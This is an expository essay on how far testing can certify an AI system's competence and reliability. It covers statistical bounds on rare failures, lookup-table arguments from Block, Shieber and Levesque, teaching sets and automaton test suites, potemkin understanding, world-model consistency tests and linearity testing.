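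Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show that a small sample with no harmful responses establishes little. For one prompt at a time, they sampled up to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) and saw no harmful responses. The upper limits on the chance of a harmful response still ranged from about 4% to 28%, because 1,000 tokens covered only between 11 and 95 responses. Their own method searches for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities the model assigns to them. This gives a lower limit that is certain but often tiny, such as 10^-8. It can prove that a model is capable of a harmful response, but not that such responses are rare.

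Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied failures that safety training has made too rare to count. "Zero is not a rate," they write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In one example, they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures, and directly measuring the rates before and after fine-tuning took a few hundred thousand attempts.

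The ALE method compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each next token. It reverses the change that fine-tuning made and exaggerates the reversal until failures are common. At one such setting, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. ALE then uses the probabilities of those failed attempts to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes as the reversal gets stronger, and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled responses, ALE can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

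This saving requires a further assumption, that the trend measured where failures are common continues to where they are rare. The method also needs the full token probabilities from both versions of the model, which an outside evaluator may not have, and it gives an estimate rather than a limit with a known error rate. A more basic difficulty for certifying a domain is that both Nazeri and colleagues and Reichherzer and colleagues mainly measure how often a model lapses when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. A model that always fails above 100 digits would look flawless if every prompt used shorter numbers.

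### Failure rates of one in a billion

For some purposes, a failure rate of one in 2,000 would be far too high. Civil aviation, for example, commonly requires fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Testing cannot normally demonstrate this level of reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear helps little, because the common ones turn up first and each remaining fault takes longer to find.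 Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They conclude that nobody has a way to validate such high reliability in complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical systems, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

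Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They set this case aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs every second. Addition is better suited to fast testing. Certifying an error rate of 10^-9 per sum takes about three billion correct answers in a row, which a model answering 1,000 sums a second would produce in five weeks. For questions that a human must grade at $10 each, the same test would cost $30 billion.

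Levy and Perl nevertheless adopt 10^-9 as the target in their example of an automatic braking system for cars. They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. At 99% confidence, this gives about 2 × 10^18 images, while the formula for a run with no errors gives about 4.6 billion.

Levy and Perl's method is designed to get more information from each image than whether the system classified it correctly. It adds small random disturbances, such as glare or noise, and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a normal curve to these scores and uses the tail to estimate the chance of a failure. Levy and Perl report that these estimates came within 1% of exact counts on the small ACAS Xu networks. That is encouraging for ordinary failure rates, but a curve that fits this well can still be badly wrong about one-in-a-billion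 events. They also acknowledge that language models' scores often don't follow a normal curve when the disturbances are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee doesn't hold when this happens.

A run of correct answers supports only a modest prediction on its own. If an evaluator starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and the system then answers n questions without failing, the chance that it will answer another n without failing is only about one in two. Other grounds for confidence can support a stronger prediction. If the evaluator is already 90% sure that the system never gives ridiculous answers, about 1,460 answers without a failure would bring the probability that its failure rate exceeds the permitted rate below 5%, compared with the 5,800 needed without that confidence. Unlike δ, this probability is about the particular system under test. But it depends on the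 initial 90%, which has to be justified by something other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system produces its answers.

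## Ruling out memorisation by counting

An evaluator often knows roughly how large a system is before testing it. A system with limited storage can't hold the answer to every question in a large domain, so if it correctly answers questions drawn at random from the whole domain, it must be working at least some of them out. This argument grew out of a dispute over a thought experiment about conversation.

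### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses by lookup alone. Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A typist can produce only finitely many strings of text in an hour, so there are finitely many hour-long conversations. Block imagines programmers listing every such conversation in which one speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what a particular person would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with its next line.

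Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge could type in an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Block raised the objection about size himself. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the machine needs 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a definition.

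That reply seems right, but it doesn't help someone certify a real system. Block's machine also wouldn't be much of a threat to its users, since it has a good answer to everything they could ask within the hour. The danger is a system that has stored answers to the test questions and few others. Whether such a system could pass depends on how the evaluator chooses the questions and how much the system can store.

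### How long a conversation a table could survive

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett defended the Turing test with what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could pass an unrestricted test without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He compared it to judging whether a city is great by checking whether, on a random day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish. A city that offers all of these usually offers much else. But Dennett admitted that a small town could pass cheaply by hiring some musicians, athletes and a cook, and renting a minor Rembrandt. A short test is therefore good evidence only if nobody has prepared the candidate for its questions.

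In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) quantifies a similar idea. An interactive proof is an exchange in which a verifier sets random challenges and becomes convinced of a claim, with a small, known chance of error. Shieber defines a general capacity for conversation as the ability to respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A system without this capacity has a chance below e^(−k/16) of responding sensibly to at least three quarters of k random sequences. This limit is about one in 500 for 100 sequences and one in 10^27 for 1,000.

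Shieber adds a limit on storage to statistics that resemble those of any random test. A machine that stores replies to k known conversations needs space proportional to k, but one that stores replies to half of all possible conversations needs space that grows exponentially with their length. A random test gives evidence about whether a machine can reply to that large a share.

Shieber estimated how much information the universe could hold to find out when a table becomes impossible. He allowed one bit for each of the smallest physically meaningful volumes, about 10^105 per cubic metre, and rounded the total up to 10^200 bits. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a table that large covers only about 670 bits. At five bits per word, that is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the estimate were too small by a factor of 10^1000,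 the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, first refined the limit to 36.6 seconds. In that time no signal could arrive from more than 36.6 light-seconds away, so the machine could not use most of the universe for storage. Allowing for this lowers the limit to about 27 seconds, and a stricter physical bound on storage, based on a region's surface area instead of its volume, lowers it to 18. For a machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds.

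Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case his tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that the surface-area bound holds however finely matter divides. He accepts that the machine is conceptually possible and claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have shown that passing a Turing test is sufficient for intelligence.

Shieber also points out that a transcript of a successful test proves nothing to a third party, because a verifier could choose questions the system has prepared for and the transcript would look the same as one from an honest test. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore has to trust that the evaluator drew the questions at random and kept them secret, or draw some of their own.

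### The summation room

Nobody can precisely list the sensible replies in a conversation, so Shieber's count is rather rough. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque moved the argument to addition. He imagines a person who can't add, sitting in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the total.

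Levesque's Book A lets someone find the sum of twenty numbers without adding. The first number gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and so on down to an entry containing the total. But the book would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A book with only 10^20 of the entries would be no use either, because the chance that it contained a random list would be one in 10^180.

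Book B is a pamphlet containing a table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorises it has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. He claims that no book can produce all the right totals without teaching its reader to add.

The hard case for this claim is Book C, which relies on a device that stores all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers. The reader uses it repeatedly to work through the list, with extra instructions for carries. Levesque counts this as addition, with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and he agrees that someone using it would not know how to add. In 2009 he thought such a device was at the limit of what people could build. An evaluator who asks for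 sums of two ten-digit numbers therefore needs to know that the system is much smaller than this device.

### Growth instead of a fixed limit

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares how lookup tables and efficient programs grow as the task gets longer. A finite table could hold replies for every possible conversation up to a fixed length, so a critic who says that no computer could ever pass a Turing test has to make a claim about resources. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, whereas the resources an efficient program needs grow only polynomially, for example in proportion to the length or its square.

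Looking at growth helps evaluators because the conclusion doesn't depend much on the state of technology. A table of sums of two n-digit numbers has 10^(2n) entries, so adding a digit to each number makes the table 100 times larger. A system with a million times more storage could cover only three more digits.

Aaronson suggests that knowing something like Spanish or the rules of bridge may mean having an internal algorithm that answers a large, possibly unbounded, set of questions in a reasonable time. He reports an argument that a compact program able to converse would need representations of abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain its small size. He finds the argument interesting but is reluctant to conclude that the difference between exponential and polynomial size decides whether a system has a mind.

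Block anticipated a definition that excludes exponential growth, and replied that adopting it would concede his main point, because it refers to what happens inside the system. He is right, and using the counting argument concedes the same point, because it combines the system's answers with a fact about its construction that the answers alone could not establish.

### A model with a trillion parameters

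Suppose a language model has 10^12 parameters of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. The sum of two ten-digit numbers has up to 11 digits and takes about 37 bits to store. If the model used all its parameters to store a table of sums, it could hold about 4 × 10^11 sums. There are 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers (allowing leading zeros), so the chance that the table contains the answer for a random pair is about four in a billion. Storing 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one entry would double that chance. Guessing the rest would add almost nothing, since even the most common total is right for only one pair in 10^10.

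One correct answer to a random question is therefore strong evidence against a pure table, and two or three rule one out beyond reasonable doubt. The evaluator needed about 5,800 correct answers to show that ridiculous answers were rare enough, but ruling out a table takes far fewer because a table this small would fail almost every question.

The calculation assumes that the model has no access to a calculator, the internet or a person, any of which would make its size irrelevant. It also assumes that the questions are spread thinly over a very large set. The earlier random test, with a mean length of ten digits, doesn't meet this second condition. If both numbers in each sum have the same length, 41% of its questions have five digits or fewer, and a table of all those sums would take up about 1% of the model's storage. A model relying on that table would still fail the test, but a good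 score on the short sums would not show that it had computed anything. To rule out a table, an evaluator should consider only sums too long for the table to cover.

### What remains once the table is gone

A system that isn't a pure table may still rely on tables for nearly everything. Suppose a system adds two ten-digit numbers by splitting each into halves. It looks up the sum of the right halves in a table of five-digit sums. For the left halves, it uses the same table if there is no carry, and a second table with one added to every sum if there is. The two tables take up about 2% of the trillion-parameter model's storage, and the system gets every ten-digit sum right. Levesque would presumably call this addition in base 100,000, because it would be easy to extend to longer numbers. But that is a judgement about how someone could modify the system, which as built cannot handle an eleventh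 digit.

Block made a similar suggestion about conversation. Real people get bored, misread things and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a small number of stored conversations and some tricks. He had in mind the tricks of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions. Shieber's bound doesn't rule out this hybrid, since it applies only to a machine that has memorised everything.

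The count also can't rule out a wrong computation that is as compact as the right one. The faulty shortcut that checks only six columns back for a carry takes hardly more space than the correct rule, and it gets nearly all random sums right. A collection of partial rules, like the "bag of heuristics" that researchers have reported in language models, could also pass.

Ruling out a lookup table for numbers of one length does not show that a system can add longer ones. The small Llama model that Barman and colleagues trained could not have memorised the answers to most of the new sums it got right, so it must have learned something more general. But it failed almost completely on numbers a digit or two longer.

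Levesque's conclusion is therefore stronger than his count supports. He says that once lookup is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. If such a procedure works for any list of numbers, or would with a trivial change, he calls it addition. His conclusion depends mainly on that condition, and passing a finite test doesn't establish that a procedure meets it.

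### Short rules that fit a lot of data

In *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015) argue that minds must compress information because they can't be giant lookup tables. Learning theory gives a more exact account of what compression guarantees.

Suppose a rule takes L bits to describe, in a language fixed before anyone saw the data, and it fits all n examples in a random sample. The Occam bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such rule has an error rate on new examples from the same distribution of at most

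(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A rule with error rate ε fits n independent examples by luck with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). There are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any bad rule with a short description will fit a large sample, but there are so many long descriptions that a bad rule with one of them may well fit by chance.

If an 800-bit rule fits a million random sums, its error rate is at most 0.056%, with δ at 5%. The bound holds even if someone chose the rule because it fitted those sums, so the training data can serve as evidence. If someone fixes the rule before drawing the sample, the L term disappears and the bound becomes 3/n.

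If the sample contains only numbers below 10^100, the bound gives much the same guarantee for addition as for a version of quus with that threshold, because both rules have short descriptions.

For large models, L is enormous. For a model with 1.6 × 10^13 bits of parameters, the bound stays above 100% until the model has fitted about 11 trillion independent examples. Researchers therefore look for a much shorter description of the trained model. Lotfi and colleagues did this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024) by restricting how training could change the parameters. For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they bounded the average prediction loss at about 12 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing evenly among all tokens, and the error rate of the model's top prediction at about 96%. Lotfi and colleagues later obtained informative bounds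 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 by counting individual tokens as data instead of whole documents.

These results show that the models learned patterns that hold beyond their training text, but the guarantees are far too loose to certify competence. The guarantees also concern average performance on ordinary text, where long sums are so rare that a model could get every one wrong with almost no effect on its score.

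## Short test sets that suffice when errors are limited in kind

Random questions are an inefficient way to check for a mistake you already suspect. For example, the single question 9,999,999 + 1 exposes an addition rule that looks only six columns back for a carry. If an evaluator could list every way a system might misunderstand a subject, a few well-chosen questions could rule them all out, even in an unbounded domain. School exams can be short for this reason.

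### Teaching sets

In 1995, the computer scientists Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied how few examples a helpful teacher needs. The learner starts with a class of possible rules and discards any that disagree with an example. A *teaching set* for a rule is a set of questions and answers that fits that rule and no other in the class. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) explains their measure of difficulty, the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples that suffices to teach any rule in the class. An evaluator can use a teaching set as a test. If a system follows one of the rules in the class and gets every question in the correct rule's teaching set right, it must be following the correct rule.

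Suppose a child adds in one of three ways: correctly, without carrying, or carrying from a column only when its two original digits add up to ten or more. These rules give 603, 593 and 503 for 368 + 235, so this one sum is a teaching set for each of them. The sum 27 + 35 would not distinguish the correct rule from the third, because both give 62.

Suppose the faulty rule might look any number of columns back. The sum 9,999,999 + 1 exposes every version that looks back six columns or fewer, and each extra 9 exposes one more version. No finite list of sums exposes them all, because a version that looks back further than the length of the longest number on the list gets every listed sum right. But an evaluator with good reason to think that the system looks back at most 20 columns needs only one sum, 1 added to the number written as 21 nines.

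The threshold systems described earlier, which output 1 above some value and 0 below it, show the same contrast. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (2020) notes that no finite set of examples can identify a threshold that could lie anywhere on a line. If the threshold can take only finitely many values, two examples are enough, one on each side. An example in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) amounts to a class containing one perfect system and, for each question, a system that fails only that question. To confirm that a system from this class is the perfect one, the evaluator has to ask every question.

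### Machines with a limited number of states

Engineers have used a version of this idea since the 1970s to test finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol determine its output and its next state. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii developed, turns a specification of the correct machine into a finite list of test inputs. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) states that a machine that passes these tests and has no more states than the specification is guaranteed to give the right outputs on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. The evaluator doesn't need to look inside the machine, but has to be able to reset it before each test.

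The test suite T consists of every combination of three parts:

T = P · I^(≤k+1) · W

For each state of the specification, P contains an input that reaches it, and W contains inputs that tell those states apart by their outputs. The tests insert every string of up to k + 1 symbols between an input from P and one from W, where k is the number of extra states the system might have.

Consider a machine that reads a string of bits and, after each bit, outputs 1 if it has seen an odd number of 1s so far and 0 otherwise. It needs two states, even and odd. It starts in the even state, and a single 1 takes it to the odd state. Reading a 0 tells the states apart, because the output is 0 from the even state and 1 from the odd one. With no extra states, the formula gives five strings: 0, 00, 10, 100 and 110. The machine produces an output after every bit, so testing 00 also tests 0, and testing 100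 also tests 10. That leaves three tests:

| Input | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 0 |
| 100 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 0, 0 |

Suppose a machine with at most two states passes. Call its starting state A. Reading a 0 from A gives 0, but reading a 0 after an initial 1 gives 1, so the initial 1 must have taken the machine to a different state, B. The final 0 in each test therefore shows which state the machine was in before reading it. The machine was in A after reading 0, in B after reading 10, and back in A after reading 11. These results determine what it does with either bit in either state, so it computes parity correctly for strings of any length.

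A machine with three states can pass the same tests and still be wrong. For example, it might enter its third state after the second 1 and output 0 from then on, which is correct for 110 but wrong for 111. Allowing for one extra state increases the suite from 5 strings to 11. Allowing for k extra states requires 3 × 2^(k+1) − 1 strings, so each extra state roughly doubles the number, and thirty would require over six billion.

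*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the evaluator's uncertainty about the system. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) points out that no finite suite works against machines of every size, so some limit on the number of states is essential. But a realistic limit may be far too high for testing to be practical. A program with only ten bits of memory can have 1,024 states, and ruling out every faulty parity machine of that size would take more than 10^308 strings.

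Column addition is also a two-state machine if the system reads the numbers one column at a time from the right. Each input symbol is a pair of digits, each output is one digit of the total, and the state is the carry. Putting 5 + 5 in the first column produces a carry, and a column of zeros after any column shows whether that column produced one. If the system has no more than two states, the W-method needs just 199 sums: the 100 sums of two numbers that end in 5, from 5 + 5 to 95 + 95, and the other 99 single-digit sums. If such a system gets these right, it can add numbers of any length.

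Knowing what kind of mistake to expect shortens the test suite far more than knowing the size of the machine. There are 100 possible columns, so each extra state the machine might have makes the suite about 100 times larger. The rule that looks six columns back needs seven states, five more than correct addition. A suite that rules out every faulty seven-state adder contains about two trillion sums, but an evaluator who suspected this fault would need only one, 9,999,999 + 1.

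Both kinds of knowledge are hard to obtain for language models. A transformer can read the whole addition problem before writing any digits, and it usually writes the leading digit first, so there is no obvious reason to treat it as a column adder. If an evaluator could show that it adds column by column, keeping only the carry between columns, they would already have established most of what the test was for.

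### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to exams. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions for which any mistaken human interpretation would lead to at least one wrong answer. In Goldman and Kearns's terms, it is a teaching set for the correct interpretation among the interpretations people might have. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will reveal the mistake when asked to define a haiku.

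A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues call a model's failures on a concept *potemkins* if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. This is slightly too strong, since an exam could also catch a misunderstanding that no person has. But nobody has a list of the misunderstandings that models can have, so nobody can check whether an exam would catch them all. A high score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts a high score on similar questions, as Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge, but it may not predict how well the model will do at anything else.

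To see how often potemkins occur, they tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone for each concept was its definition, and the models gave a correct one 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, in three ways:

- classifying examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme;
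- writing an example that met certain constraints;
- editing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

The overall potemkin rate was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both writing and editing. Someone who guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions gets about half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification to make guessing score 1. The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong. The detailed results indicate that only the classification figures were doubled, so the models failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks. The doubling makes classification look like the models' weakest task when it had the lowest error rate, though it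 was also the only one of the three in which guessing would often succeed. It would have been clearer to report 28% and mention that guessing would give 50%.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether what it had written was an example. The average incoherence score was 0.22. This score is again double the actual rate, so the models' answers conflicted about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o.

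In a further test, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. They then wrote correct and slightly incorrect answers and graded them. About 31% of the grades differed from what they should have been. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve its own mistakes. But the two self-consistency tests ranked the models very differently, so they don't seem to measure a single tendency towards incoherence. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself about 5% of the time in the first test and 43% in the second, while GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time in the first and 23% in the second.

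### Would people do better?

The experiment's main weakness is the lack of a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make. But students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, which suggests that a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and that a model that can define a concept but not use it has failed in the same way as those students.

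Some of the tasks were also quite hard. One was to construct a game whose equilibrium required a player to choose an action with a specified probability. Another was to decide whether a Reddit post showed "naive cynicism", with the correct answer set by a majority of three psychologists. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) illustrates the danger of guessing how well people would do. It re-examines an earlier claim that models lag behind people in understanding simple statements, and argues that this overestimated people and underestimated models.

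Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a correct definition was too weak a test. In a simulation, they required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then counted a model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more questions correctly. Enlarging the keystone set this way helped only modestly. However, ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 90% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of getting ten in a row right.

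The models in the study, which also included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are well out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Some newer experiments have found similar gaps between stating something and using it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had models infer the rules of invented worlds and rewrite them in a form they could apply. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two of five trials because, when rewriting the rules, it omitted or distorted one it had stated correctly. GPT-5.5 made no such mistake in five trials. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested smaller models on problems about where competing firms should locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in about 27% of cases but carried one out in 1 of 135. GPT-5-mini carried one out about 15% of the time.

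Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 newer models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. They chose questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The best five averaged 86%.

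If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes independently, it would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time. The observed figure is higher, so the mistakes cluster in particular groups of questions, as you would expect if the models had specific weaknesses. Many of these weaknesses seem to involve visual perception more than concepts, since perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models. In this study, people answering one question from each group were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent people would be over 16 answers.

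### Testing whether a model tracks the state

A definition is only one kind of diagnostic question. When the domain is a finite-state machine, the evaluator can work out which questions would reveal whether a model confuses two states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to test models that predict sequences.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" first shows why checking that each predicted step is legal isn't enough. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping disks until the board is full, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two distinct states of a minimal finite-state machine differ in which future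 sequences they allow, but the shortest sequence that reveals the difference may be long, so a test of single steps can miss it.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are legal after one history but not the other.

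Addition is a simple analogue. The endings 47 + 85 and 68 + 59 both produce a carry of 1, so 3447 + 2585 and 3468 + 2559 should have the same first two digits, 60. The ending 12 + 34 produces no carry, so 3412 + 2534 should begin with 59. A system that fails the first comparison treats two equivalent situations differently, and one that fails the second confuses two situations it should distinguish.

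In the Manhattan taxi experiment described earlier, Vafa and colleagues trained several transformers on turn-by-turn directions, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the next turns the models predicted were legal. But a model trained on the shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for compression and found only 20% of the continuations that distinguish one state from another. A model trained on random routes found almost all of these continuations but still scored only 0.50 for compression.

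Both models did well on ordinary journeys, but the one trained on shortest routes handled detours much worse. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the turns with random legal ones, it produced valid journeys only 8% of the time, while the model trained on random routes was still almost perfect. When they replaced 75% of the turns, the success rate of the model trained on random routes fell to 74%.

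They found similar inconsistencies in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about seating three people but scored 0.21 for compression. When two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating arrangements, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible.

These tests resemble the W-method, but a perfect score would not certify a model in the same sense. Vafa and colleagues sampled the states and histories and had no upper bound on the number of states a transformer might use. A model could therefore pass and still mishandle a history they didn't sample.

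Later models have done better on the taxi data. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models for six passes through the random routes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 for compression and produced valid journeys 85% of the time with 75% random detours. Also training the network to predict its own next internal state raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. But a model trained by another method scored only 0.32 for compression and still produced valid journeys 87% of the time with detours, so a low compression score doesn't reliably predict trouble with detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several turns at once improved compression but made the model slightly worse at distinguishing states.

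In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), who found a faithful street map inside the model trained on random routes, dispute what the compression test measures. They examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's internal activity placed both routes at the correct intersection in every pair, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. When they kept the routes the same but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, while the network still located the taxi correctly in 99.8% of cases. The model had represented the two routes as leading to the same place, but it lost track of its position during the long journey that followed.

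A low score is still a useful warning to anyone relying on the model for directions, since Beckmann and colleagues found that low scores usually came with more illegal turns. But the score is much weaker evidence about what the model has misunderstood. If an adding system gave different leading digits for two long sums with equivalent endings, an evaluator could test the same endings with fewer digits before them. An error that appears only in the longer sums probably has little to do with how the system carries from those endings.

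## Checking answers against each other when there is no answer key

Most of the tests described so far need an answer key. A few lines of code can generate one for addition, but nobody can look up the right forecast for next year, and checking a long proof can take an expert days. Even without a key, an evaluator may know how the answers to different questions must be related. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow should give a 30% chance of no rain. If a system gives 70% and 50%, the evaluator can tell that at least one figure needs correcting without knowing whether it will rain.

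Contradictions like this put a lower limit on the error rate. Suppose an evaluator draws pairs of related questions, and each question taken alone is a random draw from the scope. If the answers contradict each other in 10% of pairs, at least 5% of the system's answers are wrong, because at least one of the two answers in each of those pairs is wrong. But a lack of contradictions puts no upper limit on the error rate, since a system can be consistently wrong. To get an upper limit, the evaluator needs a relation that very few wrong systems satisfy.

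### The linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld analysed a relation of this kind in a 1993 paper on testing numerical programs. Warmbrand (2003) explains in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that they wanted to avoid checking one program against another, because both might contain the same mistake.

Take a program that is supposed to give the remainder when a long number is divided by 7. Remainders add up: 17 leaves 3 and 25 leaves 4, and 3 + 4 = 7, which counts as 0, the remainder of 42. Someone who can add but not divide can therefore test the program, f, as follows:

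1. Draw x and y at random from the whole numbers below N, where N is a large multiple of 7.
2. Add them, subtracting N if the total reaches N, so that it stays in the range.
3. Ask the program for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y).
4. Check that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), subtracting 7 from the left-hand side if it reaches 7.

A correct program passes every time. Less obviously, a program that nearly always passes must be close to a *linear* function, meaning one that satisfies the equation for every x and y. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves this for functions between finite groups. A finite group is a finite set with an operation that works like adding hours on a clock, where you never leave the set and can always undo a step. If f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of its inputs, each check fails with a probability of at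 least

min(δ/2, 1/6)

So if checks fail with a probability ρ below 1/6, f matches some linear function on all but a fraction 2ρ of its inputs. After 1,000 checks without a failure, the formula for a clean run gives a ρ of at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, so f differs from a linear function on at most 0.6% of inputs. Goldreich also gives a sharper bound, which reduces this to about 0.1% because each check has three chances to hit a wrong answer.

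The proof constructs the linear function by voting. For each x, treat f(x + r) − f(r) as a vote on the value at x, with one vote for every r, and let g(x) be the most common vote. Wherever f disagrees with at least half the votes, at least half the checks fail, so this can happen on at most 2ρ of the inputs. Everywhere else, f and g agree. Goldreich then shows that at least 1 − 2ρ of the votes on any x equal g(x). For any x and y, each of these equations therefore holds for at least 1 − 2ρ of the possible values of r:

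g(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)
g(y) = f(r) − f(r − y)
g(x + y) = f(x + r) − f(r − y)

If ρ is below 1/6, the three chances of failure add up to less than 1, so all three equations hold for at least one r. For that r, adding g(x) and g(y) cancels f(r) and leaves g(x + y), so g is linear.

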